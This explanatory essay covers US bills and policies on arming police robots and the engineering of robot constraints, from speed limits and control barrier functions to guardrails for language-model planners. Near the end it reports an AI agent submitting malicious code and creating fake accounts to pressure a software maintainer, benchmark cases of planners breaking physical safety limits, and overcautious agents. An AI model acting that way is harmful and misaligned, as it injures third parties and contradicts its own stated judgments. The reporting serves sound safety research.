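New York City has not yet passed an ordinance against arming police robots. Its police department's policy forbids arming them, and in 2026 council member Jennifer Gutiérrez proposed a bill to make that ban permanent, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. The bill would also ban using any robot in a way likely to injure someone, but it does not cover drones. Two other council members introduced a similar bill in 2021, and Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended it as a model for other cities.

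State bills have come closer to becoming law. California's AB 2681 would have banned anyone, including police, from making, selling or operating a robot equipped with a weapon. Both chambers passed it unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 22, 2024, four days after the Lubbock standoff. According to Police Magazine (2024), he wrote that police sometimes use remotely operated robots "to deploy less-lethal force" against armed and barricaded suspects and drive them into the open. That use closely resembles what happened in Lubbock.

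The Massachusetts bill, H.5444, has an exception for police, but a narrower one than Newsom would have wanted. *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026) defines a weapon as any device designed to threaten, incapacitate, injure or kill a person, including chemical irritants and explosives. Anyone who puts one on a robot would face at least 18 months in prison, whereas the penalty was only a fine in the 2023 version. Police could use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and for related testing and training. The Daily Hampshire Gazette describes this as an exception for bomb disposal or imminent threats, which makes it sound wider than it is, because even during an imminent threat police could use the robot's weapon only on property, such as a door, and not on a person.

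A separate clause bans using a robot to physically restrain someone, even for police officers and others acting "under color of law". The operator in Lubbock would have broken the law twice, first with the gas and then by pinning Delarosa down. But the property exception could cause trouble in a case like Dallas. If police destroy a wall that a sniper is sheltering behind, they may kill him while claiming to have damaged a building.

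New York State has two different bills. The Responsible Robotics Act is aimed at civilians and, like the Massachusetts bill, would let police use armed robots for explosives and for destroying property in an emergency. S 3049 would ban police from using armed robots, unarmed robots that "may potentially cause injury", and robots for surveillance, according to Legilist's *S 3049* (2025). Read literally, it would also ban bomb squads' robots, because any machine heavy enough to move a bomb could injure someone.

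The table compares the main measures.

| Measure | Would it ban the Dallas bomb? | Would it ban the Lubbock gas? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco policy | Yes | No | Adopted in 2022 |
| California AB 2681 | Yes | Yes | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Yes, though the property exception leaves room for dispute | Yes | Passed the House; stalled in the Senate |
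| New York S 3049 | Yes | Yes | In a Senate committee; last action in January 2026 |
| Ohio House Bill 251 | No, it covers only drones | No | In force since October 2026 |

The Massachusetts House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on May 20, 2026. The bill went to the Senate's Ways and Means Committee the next day, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed it there at the end of August, a month after the formal session ended on July 31. The law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) had called the bill the furthest advanced of its kind and suggested that legislators might attach it to an economic development package. They tried that in 2024, but negotiators removed similar Senate-approved language from the final deal, according to Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Moves To Pull The Plug On Armed Robots* (2026). Pending bills in Massachusetts and New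 York lapse when the two-year sessions end around the new year, and their sponsors will have to refile them.

Ohio now bans lethal weapons on drones, and section 363 of a 2018 federal aviation law prohibits drones armed with dangerous weapons. Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, on November 30, 2026, that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. That claim is too strong for drones, but it is right about ground robots in nearly the whole country.

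### The police case for armed robots

Supporters of armed police robots usually begin with the example of an active shooter. Someone may die with every minute of delay, and so may the first officers to enter the building. If a robot can go in and stop the gunman, police don't have to choose between risking officers and waiting outside. Dallas is the obvious precedent, because the gunman there had already killed five officers. According to the Policing Project, many who make this argument say they have no current plans to arm a robot but don't want legislators to rule it out.

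Their other argument, which people who want fewer police killings should take seriously, is that robots with less-lethal weapons could save suspects' lives. An officer who is close to an armed man and fears for his life may shoot him. If a robot can deliver gas or an electric shock while the officer stays behind cover, the suspect is more likely to survive. In Lubbock, the police had already shot Delarosa once, but they took him alive after the robot released the gas. If a state bans such robots, its police have to use guns or send officers to throw the gas in by hand.

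Supporters can also point out that police haven't rushed to use these weapons. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that companies had made specialised claymores, a kind of directional mine, to end barricade standoffs, but that departments didn't want them.

A bill in Congress would let police test drones carrying non-lethal devices for use in active shootings and hostage-taking. Senator Jim Justice introduced the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act in April 2026. It would set up a programme at the FAA to study the drones and give SWAT teams a faster way to get permission to fly them. According to the Office of Senator Jim Justice, such drones could protect officers, captives, bystanders and "even the suspected criminal". The Senate bill allows non-lethal weapons "such as a taser". An earlier House version from May 2025, with nearly the same title,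 would have barred weapons and allowed devices such as loudspeakers, strobe lights and sound emitters (McNabb, 2025, *Congress Targets Active Shooter Situations with New Deescalation Drone Bill*). Bill Sponsor (2026) recorded no action on the Senate bill after its introduction, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

The active-shooter argument fits drones better than bomb robots. A bomb squad needs time to bring a robot to the scene and prepare it, and by then the shooting has often stopped or become a siege, as it had in Dallas. In a siege, police can usually wait, talk, or send in an unarmed robot with a camera. A drone from a rooftop might arrive while people are still dying, but that is also when police know least about what is happening, and a robot's camera can mislead them. During the attack on the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, police sent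 in a robot and saw a battery part that had fallen out of an exit sign or a smoke detector and lay next to a body. According to Calo, they believed the gunman had strapped explosives to some of his victims.

The less-lethal argument is stronger, but its strength depends on what police would otherwise have done. Gas from a robot saves a life if it replaces a rifle shot, but adds an injury if it replaces another three hours of negotiation. Opponents expect more cases of the second kind, because officers may use force more readily on someone they see on a screen. Researchers could test this by comparing sieges where police had such a robot with similar sieges where they did not, counting all injuries as well as shootings. The Lubbock case alone can't settle the question, because Delarosa might have come out anyway or might have shot someone.

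Ordinary accidents are also a risk. According to Governing, a San Francisco police robot dropped some antique grenades in 2011 and ran over them, but none went off.

### A moratorium on force by robot

Both arguments depend partly on evidence that nobody has yet, and the Policing Project at New York University's law school wants police to wait for it. Its proposed moratorium would bar agencies from arming a robot for use against a person, and from using any robot or attachment in a way reasonably likely to kill, injure or physically threaten someone. A companion rule would bar robots from deliberately touching people without their consent or blocking their way, except in a rescue or to keep them away from a hazard.

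The Policing Project gives two reasons for not arming police robots for now. The first is that weak police oversight and laws that often shield officers from liability make it unreasonably risky. The second is that researchers know too little about how robots that use force affect people and their rights. A task force could examine the products on the market, consult the communities most likely to encounter them, and set standards for accuracy and security. It could also propose making police liable for reckless or negligent injuries. Max Isaacs, a legal scholar cited earlier, told Governing that his team doesn't claim an armed robot could never be appropriate.

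Even if research showed that robots with tear gas prevent shootings, the first ground for the moratorium would still apply wherever an injured person had no real chance of holding the police to account. A legislature that adopts the moratorium should therefore specify what has to change before it ends. If it names only a date or a report, the moratorium may end while oversight is still as weak as before.

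EFF goes further and wants a permanent ban. In June 2026 it asked legislators to cover both drones and ground robots, to forbid all bodily harm, including pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers, and to stop cities from buying armed machines. It also wants limits on multi-purpose robots so that they can't cause harm. Like the moratorium, the ban would cover the pinning in Lubbock, which a list of forbidden weapons would miss because the weapon was the robot's own weight.

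Police can fairly object that rules this broad might stop an operator from using a robot to push a rifle out of a wounded man's reach, or to block a doorway so that he can't get back to his hostages. A legislature could allow contact of that kind without allowing a robot to spray, shock or crush anyone, but it would have to define the permitted contact carefully.

### Which prohibitions last

If a city sells its robot or gives it to a smaller town, the city's policy no longer applies. The maker's terms may or may not bind the new owner, depending on how the contract deals with resale, and a surplus military robot may never have had such terms. A state ban applies to whoever holds the robot, as long as it stays in the state. A hardware limit, such as a missing connector, remains in place regardless of the robot's owner or location.

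If the maker changes its policy, as Skydio's chief executive has changed his mind, its pledge stops applying immediately, and the next software update may unlock a locked interface. State law still applies, and a robot already delivered without a mount or connector stays that way unless the police send it back for a refit.

Any ban on arming police robots is hardest to maintain in an emergency. San Francisco's first policy reserved deadly force for emergencies, when a commander would most want it anyway, and department rules on arming robots usually make the same exception. A statute can't physically stop a police chief with five dead officers, who might break it and trust a grand jury to understand. But under a law like the one proposed in Massachusetts, he would risk prison and the injured person could sue, so he would have reason to look for another way first. Only building the robot so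 that it can't carry or deliver the weapon prevents its use regardless of what the commander is willing to risk.

A city can build the weapons ban into the hardware of patrol robots and camera drones and lose very little. It should also have a law, because someone could get around the hardware by taping on a self-contained weapon. A bomb robot needs its arm, so the city must rely mainly on the law, which should forbid using the robot to harm people, whatever it is carrying. A department can add a practical obstacle by storing explosives separately from the robot and requiring that a bomb technician outside the incident commander's authority release them. In Dallas, such a technician could have asked whether gas would work instead of explosives.

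## Building constraints into the control software

Designers can leave a weapon mount off a patrol robot, but the robot still has to move, and one as heavy as Dublin's K5 can injure people just by driving into them. Designers therefore restrict its movements while it runs. The simplest restrictions are a speed limit and a boundary on a map. The most complex ones check every command before it reaches the motors and change any that would break a constraint.

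### Limits on speed and contact

A speed limit is easy to build. The motor controller replaces any command above the maximum with the maximum, and a separate circuit can measure how fast the wheels turn and cut the power if the controller fails. It is harder to decide what the maximum should be. A 180 kg patrol robot moving at 1.3 metres a second, an ordinary walking pace, has a kinetic energy of

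½ × 180 × 1.3² ≈ 150 joules

That is about the energy of a 15 kg weight that has fallen one metre.

The most detailed limits on contact come from factories, where collaborative robots work beside people without a fence. The research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers developed these limits, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then included them in a specification, ISO/TS 15066. The Robot Report says the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, has absorbed that specification. The consultancy IBF Solutions explains that the limits depend on whether the robot clamps part of the body, so that the person can't move away, or only pushes it. For the chest, InMotion's *Cobot Safety* gives a limit of 140 newtons for clamped contact and about twice that for a brief push.

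These are limits on force, so they need converting before anyone can compare them with 150 joules. If the chest behaves like a spring of stiffness k, compressing it until it pushes back with force F takes F²/2k of energy. InMotion lists the chest's stiffness as 25 newtons per millimetre, which gives:

- clamped contact: 140² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 0.4 joules
- brief push: 280² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules

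The patrol robot carries nearly 100 times the larger figure. If it hit a 70 kg man who was free to move backwards, only about 43 joules would go into compressing his chest, but that is still 27 times the limit. The rest would keep him and the robot moving. On this simple model, the robot would have to slow to about 0.25 metres a second to stay within the limit for a brief push, and to 0.07 if the man had a wall behind him. A thick layer of foam, five times softer than the chest, would raise the first speed to about 0.6. A harder knock wouldn't necessarily do serious harm, since the factory limits allow for little injury of any kind. But those limits are for adults at work, and a robot in a parking garage could also hit a toddler.

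None of these limits binds a police robot. ISO's (2025) standard for industrial robot applications excludes law enforcement, as well as service robots in places open to the public. The current standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, excludes "military or public force application robots". When ISO (2014) published it, there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on how hard a collision must be to cause pain or injury. A second edition will cover professional as well as personal service robots, but the draft from ISO (2024) keeps the exclusion. The draft also defines a "hazardous speed" only as one that creates an unacceptable risk, so the manufacturer must work out the number. ISO lists the final draft as awaiting approval. A separate draft report, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), proposes force, pressure and energy limits for contact with moving machinery in general,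 but it went back to committee in February 2026.

A police force can still write the factory limits into its contract. ISO (2016) noted that the principles behind them could be useful outside industry. The force should ask for a low speed near people, not just a low top speed, and should check that the robot can stop in time. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second. From 1.3 metres per second, it stops in 0.95 metres, so braking when someone is a metre away is barely enough. On a wet floor, if the brakes slow it by only 1 metre per second every second, the same robot hits that person at about 0.7 metres per second.

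### Geofences

To enforce a geofence, the software compares the robot's position with a boundary on a map and blocks commands that would take the robot across it. The software has to act before the robot reaches the boundary. A drone that flies at 15 metres a second and can slow by 5 metres a second every second needs 22.5 metres to stop. If its satellite position may be wrong by 5 metres, it has to start braking 27.5 metres from the boundary. Between tall buildings the error can be much larger, and indoors the robot usually has to work out its position from its own map and sensors.

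The software also needs a rule for a robot that is already outside the boundary, such as a drone that the wind has blown over the line. The rule should allow only movements that bring the drone back, because blocking all movement there would strand it over someone's garden.

Geofences suit rules about where a robot may not go, such as keeping a patrol robot out of a playground. They don't limit how the robot behaves within the permitted area, and they are only as reliable as the position signal, which an attacker can jam or fake.

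### Rule monitors

Some constraints concern the order of events, such as the rule that police must give an arrested person the warning before questioning. For these, designers use a rule monitor, a program that watches the robot's actions as they happen and intervenes when one breaks a rule. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, describes a language for writing such rules. Each rule can have four parts: the events that trigger the check, the condition that must hold and for how long, later events that would make the check irrelevant, and a countermeasure. For the police warning, these might be:

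1. **Trigger:** an officer has recorded an arrest.
2. **Condition:** the robot asks no questions until the warning has finished playing.
3. **What ends the check:** the officer records a release.
4. **Countermeasure:** the software mutes the loudspeaker and alerts the officer.

Costantini argues that checks before deployment are not enough for software that keeps learning, because nobody can list in advance everything it will encounter or every new goal it may form. But a monitor catches only what its rules describe. The monitor described above, for example, never starts if the officer forgets to record the arrest. Costantini also quotes earlier researchers who called writing these rules "the biggest bottleneck" in using such monitors.

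Timing also limits what monitors can do. A monitor that runs every two seconds is fast enough for the police warning. But a patrol robot at walking pace travels 2.6 metres in that time, so preventing collisions requires a component that acts on every command.

Costantini would also let software use rules it has learned to block behaviour its designers hardwired. A police force buying such a robot should be wary of this, because while a learned rule that stops it from filming a bedroom might be welcome, the same mechanism could remove a safe default such as calling an ambulance.

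### Safety filters and the two-metre rule

A safety filter sits between the planner, which chooses where the robot goes, and the motors. It passes acceptable commands unchanged and alters or blocks the rest. It works the same way whether the commands come from a hand-written program, a learned policy or a language model.

Many filters use a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain the method. The designer first defines a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The filter then keeps h from falling too fast:

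dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

Suppose a robot has to stay at least 2 metres from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 2. With γ set to 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5h metres a second:

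- from 4 metres away, h = 2 and it may approach at 1 metre a second
- from 3 metres away, h = 1 and it may approach at 0.5 metres a second
- at 2 metres, h = 0 and it may not approach at all

A robot that always approaches at the maximum allowed speed halves its remaining distance to the two-metre line about every 1.4 seconds. It never needs to brake hard, because even at 4 metres it is slowing by only 0.5 metres per second each second.

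Simpler conditions work less well. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays within a safe set if h never falls when h is zero. But a robot that followed only this rule could drive at a person at full speed and then have to stop instantly 2 metres away. If the designer instead never let h fall, the robot could never approach anyone, even from across a car park. The barrier condition avoids both problems, and Ames and colleagues describe it as minimally restrictive.

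In each cycle, the filter looks for the command u that is closest to the planner's command and still meets the condition:

minimise ½‖u − u_planned‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

If the planner directs the robot straight at someone 3 metres away at 1.3 metres a second, the filter cuts the speed to 0.5. If the planned path is 60 degrees to one side of the person, the robot approaches at only 0.65 metres a second. The filter reduces the approach speed to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed of about 1.1 unchanged, so the robot passes the person on a wider path. Because h measures only distance, the filter would also let the robot circle the person indefinitely at 2 metres, which most people would find threatening.

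This example assumes that the robot can set its speed directly. Many robots control their acceleration instead, which changes the distance only after a delay. The *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) covers high-order barrier functions, which handle this case, and adaptive ones, which engineers use when they don't know exact properties of the robot, such as the weight of its load.

### Arkin's ethical governor

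The best-known filter in machine ethics is much older than most of this work and controls a weapon. Arkin developed his "ethical governor" for autonomous military robots with US Army funding and set it out in a 2009 book. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a revised version. It operates only if someone has authorised the robot to use lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and if there is a military need. It then works through these steps:

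1. The robot's ordinary controller proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It recalculates them in every cycle.
3. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot holds fire and may move to get a better view.
4. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break even one, the governor blocks it.
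5. It checks the obligations, which come from the rules of engagement. Unless at least one requires the attack, the governor blocks it.
6. It searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If no combination is proportionate, the robot doesn't fire.
7. A final component, the "lethality permitter", passes the command to the weapon or suppresses it. After a suppression, the governor tells the operator which constraint was at stake and lets the robot make a new plan.

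In one simulated mission, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because its rules prohibit attacks on cultural landmarks and the cemetery counted as one. In another, it let a drone bomb a convoy from a position that spared a nearby hospital and block of flats but might have killed people in a taxi.

Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within set limits. He calls his version ethical because its limits come from ethical principles. It prohibits any violation of civilians' rights and weighs the remaining harm against the military need. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) nevertheless gives a vehicle with this governor as an example of an implicit ethical agent. There too, a machine counts as implicit if it is unable to do what is forbidden. The governor removes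 the forbidden attacks from the vehicle's options, so the vehicle's autonomy plays no part in keeping it within the rules.

The weighing in step 6 doesn't change Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' verdict. They argue that a machine that receives a table of outcomes and works out the best one is only calculating. An agent counts as explicit only if some theory of ethical action partly predicts how it behaves and nobody can guarantee that it will always comply. By this test, Winfield's rescue robot would probably be implicit too, although he calls it explicit.

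The two sides mostly address different questions. Arkin describes where the rules come from, while Dyrkolbotn and colleagues describe how the machine comes to obey them. Their account is more useful to a buyer because it makes clear that the manufacturer has to prove the vehicle can't take forbidden actions. But the governor prevents those actions only as long as its information is right. If the vehicle mistakes a hospital for a barracks, it will bomb the hospital even if every step works as designed. Arkin and colleagues assume that the robot can identify targets accurately, but admit that this was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations".

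According to the technology writer Hyman, Arkin submitted the project without learning whether the US defence department planned to use the design. Arkin told Robohub that the same approach could work in service robots, and his group later developed an "intervening" governor for health care. A weapon can nearly always hold fire, but a care robot that blocks its own action may leave a patient without help.

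### When the sensors are wrong

A barrier function also depends on accurate information. If the sensor in the two-metre example always overstates the distance by 0.5 metres, the filter calculates h as d + 0.5 − 2, and the robot approaches too fast at every distance.

| True distance | Sensed distance | Approach speed the rule allows | Approach speed the filter permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 4.5 m | 1 m/s | 1.25 m/s |
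| 3 m | 3.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.5 m | 0 | 0.25 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 2 m | None; it must back away | 0 |

The robot stops 1.5 metres from the person, but its log records a stop at 2 metres. An engineer who reads only the log will conclude that the constraint held. To find the error, someone has to measure the distance independently, with a tape measure or a fixed camera.

Barrier functions do cope with some errors. Ames and colleagues note that if noise or a flaw in the robot's model pushes it out of the safe set, the condition drives it back, because it requires a negative h to rise. This works if the robot skids too close and detects the error, but not if its sensor wrongly shows a safe distance. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. In this example,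 the relaxed set begins at 1.5 metres.

Designers usually allow for sensor error by adding a margin. If the sensor can be off by up to 0.5 metres, they set h to the sensed distance minus 2.5. The robot then stops at least 2 metres away, but it may stop as far as 3 metres away when the sensor underestimates the distance, which could make it useless in a corridor. Better sensors therefore make the robot more useful as well as safer.

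No margin helps if the robot fails to detect the person, because it then has no distance to put into h. Designers can fit two different kinds of sensor and use the shorter reading, treat any area the sensors can't see as occupied, and slow the robot when the sensors disagree. A cut-off bumper is a sensible last resort for a patrol robot, although it would hamper a bomb robot.

### When two constraints conflict

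A filter can work only if at least one command satisfies every constraint. Suppose the patrol robot is at the edge of its geofence and a man 3 metres away walks towards it at 1 metre a second. The gap must not close faster than 0.5 metres a second, so the robot has to retreat at 0.5 metres a second, but that would take it outside the geofence. The filter's calculation has no solution. If the programmers planned for this, the robot stops and reports the conflict; otherwise, the motors may continue to follow the last valid command. The log records conflicts as cycles in which the filter found no command, so a buyer can ask how often this happened in trials and what the robot did next.

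Designers can avoid many conflicts by choosing constraints that a robot can satisfy by standing still. For example, "Stay 2 metres from people" may require the robot to move, so designers could replace it with "Don't drive towards anyone within 2 metres". Constraints of the second kind can't conflict as long as the robot can stop in time, because a stationary robot satisfies all of them. People can still walk right up to the robot, but this matters little if it is standing still. Arkin's prohibitions work in the same way, because holding fire satisfies every one.

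Some constraints do require movement, such as keeping a fire exit clear. For these, the designer can rank the constraints, or let the filter break one at a cost:

minimise ½‖u − u_planned‖² + pδ² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh − δ

Here δ is how far the robot breaks the constraint, and p is the penalty for doing so. If the designer gives the two-metre rule a large penalty and the geofence a small one, the robot backs out of its zone to keep away from the man. The designer has decided, before any emergency, that the man's space matters more than the boundary. This is an ethical judgement, even though the robot only calculates, so a police force should ask to see the penalties.

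A ranking works for conflicts that someone has foreseen. Twenty constraints make 190 pairs, any of which might conflict, so there is good reason to have few constraints. Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues (2018), in *Ethics by Design*, note that a machine may have to decide even when every option violates some ethical principle, as in Scheutz's case of the robot with no permissible actions left. They expect explicit ethical reasoning to be necessary only in special circumstances, such as a conflict between principles or a situation outside the limits the designers had judged ethical. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues give the example of a car that could greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident by breaking a traffic rule.

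Dennis and Slavkovik (2018), like Rosas, would use explicit agents only where the setting is too complex or unpredictable for designers to assess the moral choices in advance. This seems right for a car at speed, which can't always stop and let a person decide. But a patrol robot at walking pace usually can, even when it meets a conflict that nobody foresaw.

### When stopping is dangerous

All of this relies on stopping as the safe default, but stopping can also do harm in places other than a doorway that paramedics need. A legged robot that loses power on a staircase may fall on whoever is behind it, and a drone can hover only until its battery runs out. A care robot that freezes halfway through lifting a patient leaves her suspended. Engineers tend to test whether a robot stops but seldom whether it stops somewhere sensible, so the problem often goes unnoticed until the robot enters service.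 Overcautious software, like some of the agents in Kuzmenko and Shvai's 2025 simulations, would make such stops more frequent.

The draft ISO standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* treats power failure or shutdown as a hazard, and its contents list also includes stability and moving the robot in an emergency. *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione, 2021) calls for makers to specify how a robot will behave when its autonomous functions are off, and to move from "fail-safe" to "fail-operational" designs. A fail-safe robot shuts down when a part breaks, while a fail-operational one has enough backup parts to continue with a reduced task, such as using a second battery and a simple controller to move slowly to the nearest wall.

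Another approach is to let the robot enter places where it couldn't safely stop only if it has a way out. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) expresses this idea mathematically. The method predicts the robot's path over a set time and requires h to stay at or above zero throughout. The path must also end in a region where a backup controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The paper proves that a robot that starts within these limits can stay within them by following the predicted path and then switching to the backup.

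For a patrol robot, the safe region might be any spot against a wall and away from doors. The robot would enter a doorway only if the software predicted that the robot could reach such a spot on the other side. If someone then stepped into its path, the prediction would be wrong and the robot might still have to stop in the doorway. So a 180 kg robot should also have a brake release that a paramedic can find without instructions, and wheels that turn freely once the brake is off.

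## Constraining robots whose actions are planned by a language model

A control barrier function can keep a robot arm from hitting anyone, but the arm can stay within its movement limits and still ruin a phone by lowering it into a bowl of water. This mattered little when robots did only the few jobs programmed into them. A robot that takes its plans from a language model will attempt almost anything a person asks for in ordinary words, so its designers also have to constrain the results of its actions.

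### From an order to a movement

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains how a system that Google DeepMind released in July 2026 divides the work between two models. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, takes in video and speech, breaks an order into steps and tracks progress. A second model, called a vision-language-action model, uses the current camera images to turn each step into motor commands.

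The planner controls the robot only through functions that a developer declared in advance, such as driving to a place or running the action model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, demonstrate this with the robot Spot, which fetches popcorn when someone asks for it. Other systems give the model more freedom. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic distinguish four arrangements, in which the model sets the forces itself, writes a control program, gives high-level commands to a trained controller, or trains its own controller. High-level commands are the easiest to constrain, because a designer can read the list.

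Such a planner is hard to place in Moor's scheme. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical considerations to choose what to do. If someone asks the model whether a robot should take away a man's crutches, it will probably answer no and give good reasons. That is weak evidence that it is an explicit agent, because it produces its plans and its answers separately, and nothing ensures that they are consistent. It is not an implicit agent either, since it can still do things that its own answers describe as wrong. Experiments are needed to find out whether ethical considerations guide its actions, and the results may change with the wording of the order.

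### Good answers and harmful actions

Most safety tests of language models score only text, according to the survey *From bits to atoms* (2026). *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests models' understanding of physical danger with ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of a Google DeepMind benchmark. Models read 319 written scenarios based on American hospital reports and had to identify the most likely injury. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right 92.3% of the time on average. When models had to judge how a proposed action would affect the danger, the best score was 74%.

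Another part of the benchmark gave each model a picture and a description of its supposed body. In one example, the robot could lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and the user asked it to point to the objects it could safely lift. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the responses broke the stated limits. Part of the gap between these results and the text results comes from the switch to pictures, so the gap doesn't only reflect models failing to follow rules they know. The models are also more than a year old.

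*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models from autumn 2026 on robots that actually moved, with 92 tasks for a simulated arm and 13 for a real one. People judged the outcomes, counting a run as harmful if it caused harm or came close, for instance by carrying a knife over someone's hand. Without added safeguards, harm rates ranged from 9% for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 77% for Grok 4.7 on the real arm.

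The models did moderately well when the order itself was harmful and worse when a harmless order needed a careful plan. When asked to move a cup of milk to a basket, GPT-6 Astra carried it directly over a power strip. Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of a user who had mentioned a pear allergy in the previous round. Either model could surely have explained why these actions were unwise, but the planners rarely checked for such dangers while carrying out another task.

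Software agents provide more direct evidence of the gap. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests run with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI then replayed the scenario and published the results that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When researchers asked the model separately, it often said that an attack would be harmful. Yet it attacked just as often when they told it that the target was a real, unrelated person.

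A cyberattack is very different from a robot fetching a bag, and newer Claude models attacked less, but robots now use planners of the same general kind. A police force would learn very little about how a robot will behave by asking its planner about ethics before buying the robot.

### Written principles for the planner

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that language models have removed the obstacle to building Asimov's laws into robots. They recall that roboticists dismissed the idea in 2009 because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A designer can now write a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language, and put it in front of every request to the model. Google DeepMind's earlier AutoRT robots had a handwritten constitution. According to OODA Loop, they also had a physical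 kill switch and stopped if the force on their joints passed a threshold.

Sermanet and colleagues wanted rules for situations that nobody would think of while sitting at a desk, so they had models generate them:

1. They start with an ordinary photograph of a home or office.
2. A model proposes a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator makes the change.
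3. The model writes good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, with rules that would rule out the bad ones. One such rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
4. Software merges the rules into a constitution and leaves out any that repeat or conflict with earlier ones.
5. A model looks for a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to cover it, and repeats this until it finds no more cases.

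To score a constitution, the researchers showed a model a scene and an instruction, asked whether the instruction broke the rules, and compared its answers with human judgements. The best constitution reached 84.3% agreement, which beat human-written constitutions and no constitution but still left about one disagreement in six. The amending step alone raised one constitution's agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. The test measures only how well the model classifies instructions, so a robot could score well and still carry milk over a power strip.

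The amending step is also risky for police robots. In one example, a robot that obeys Asimov's First Law refuses to perform life-saving surgery because cutting a patient injures him. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead. That is sensible in an operating theatre, but it replaces a flat prohibition with a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. The same amendment would let a police robot injure a suspect whenever its planner predicted that doing so would prevent greater harm. A department that wants an absolute ban on force has to protect the ban from amendment. Sermanet and colleagues insist that people review and edit every constitution before a robot uses it, and the department's reviewers should look for exceptions as well as mistakes.

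A constitution in the planner's prompt is also only as secure as the rest of the prompt. Sermanet and colleagues found that long, specific constitutions withstood a deliberately corrupted model better than short ones, which depend more on the model being disposed to behave well. They also outlined, but did not build, a separate "safety brain" that would check instructions before they reached the robot's body.

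The latest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, more closely matches a planner's actual work. According to Parada, it tests whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the robot's functions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. The launch posts include no scores for it, but Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restarts it once the area is clear.

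*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, argues that passing such a benchmark certifies a model's behaviour under test conditions, but doesn't certify the whole robot or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids customers to use the model for safety-critical work, including health care, transport and anything else where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. This ban seems to cover most police work with robots. However, it is a rule for customers, and the model will still plan actions for a bomb squad's Spot robot.

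### Checking the plan from outside

Since people can talk robots of this kind out of their instructions, some designers put the constraint where the person giving the orders can't reach it. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present a system of this kind called RoboGuard. It uses a second language model that never sees the user's words. This model receives only a description of the robot, a few general rules and the robot's current map of places, objects and people. It works through the rules one at a time and translates each into a formula about what the robot may do in those surroundings. RoboGuard then joins the formulas:

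φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a plan has to satisfy all of them. Suppose one rule is to keep fire exits clear and the map shows an exit at the end of a corridor. The second model might write

φ₁ = □¬goto(exit)

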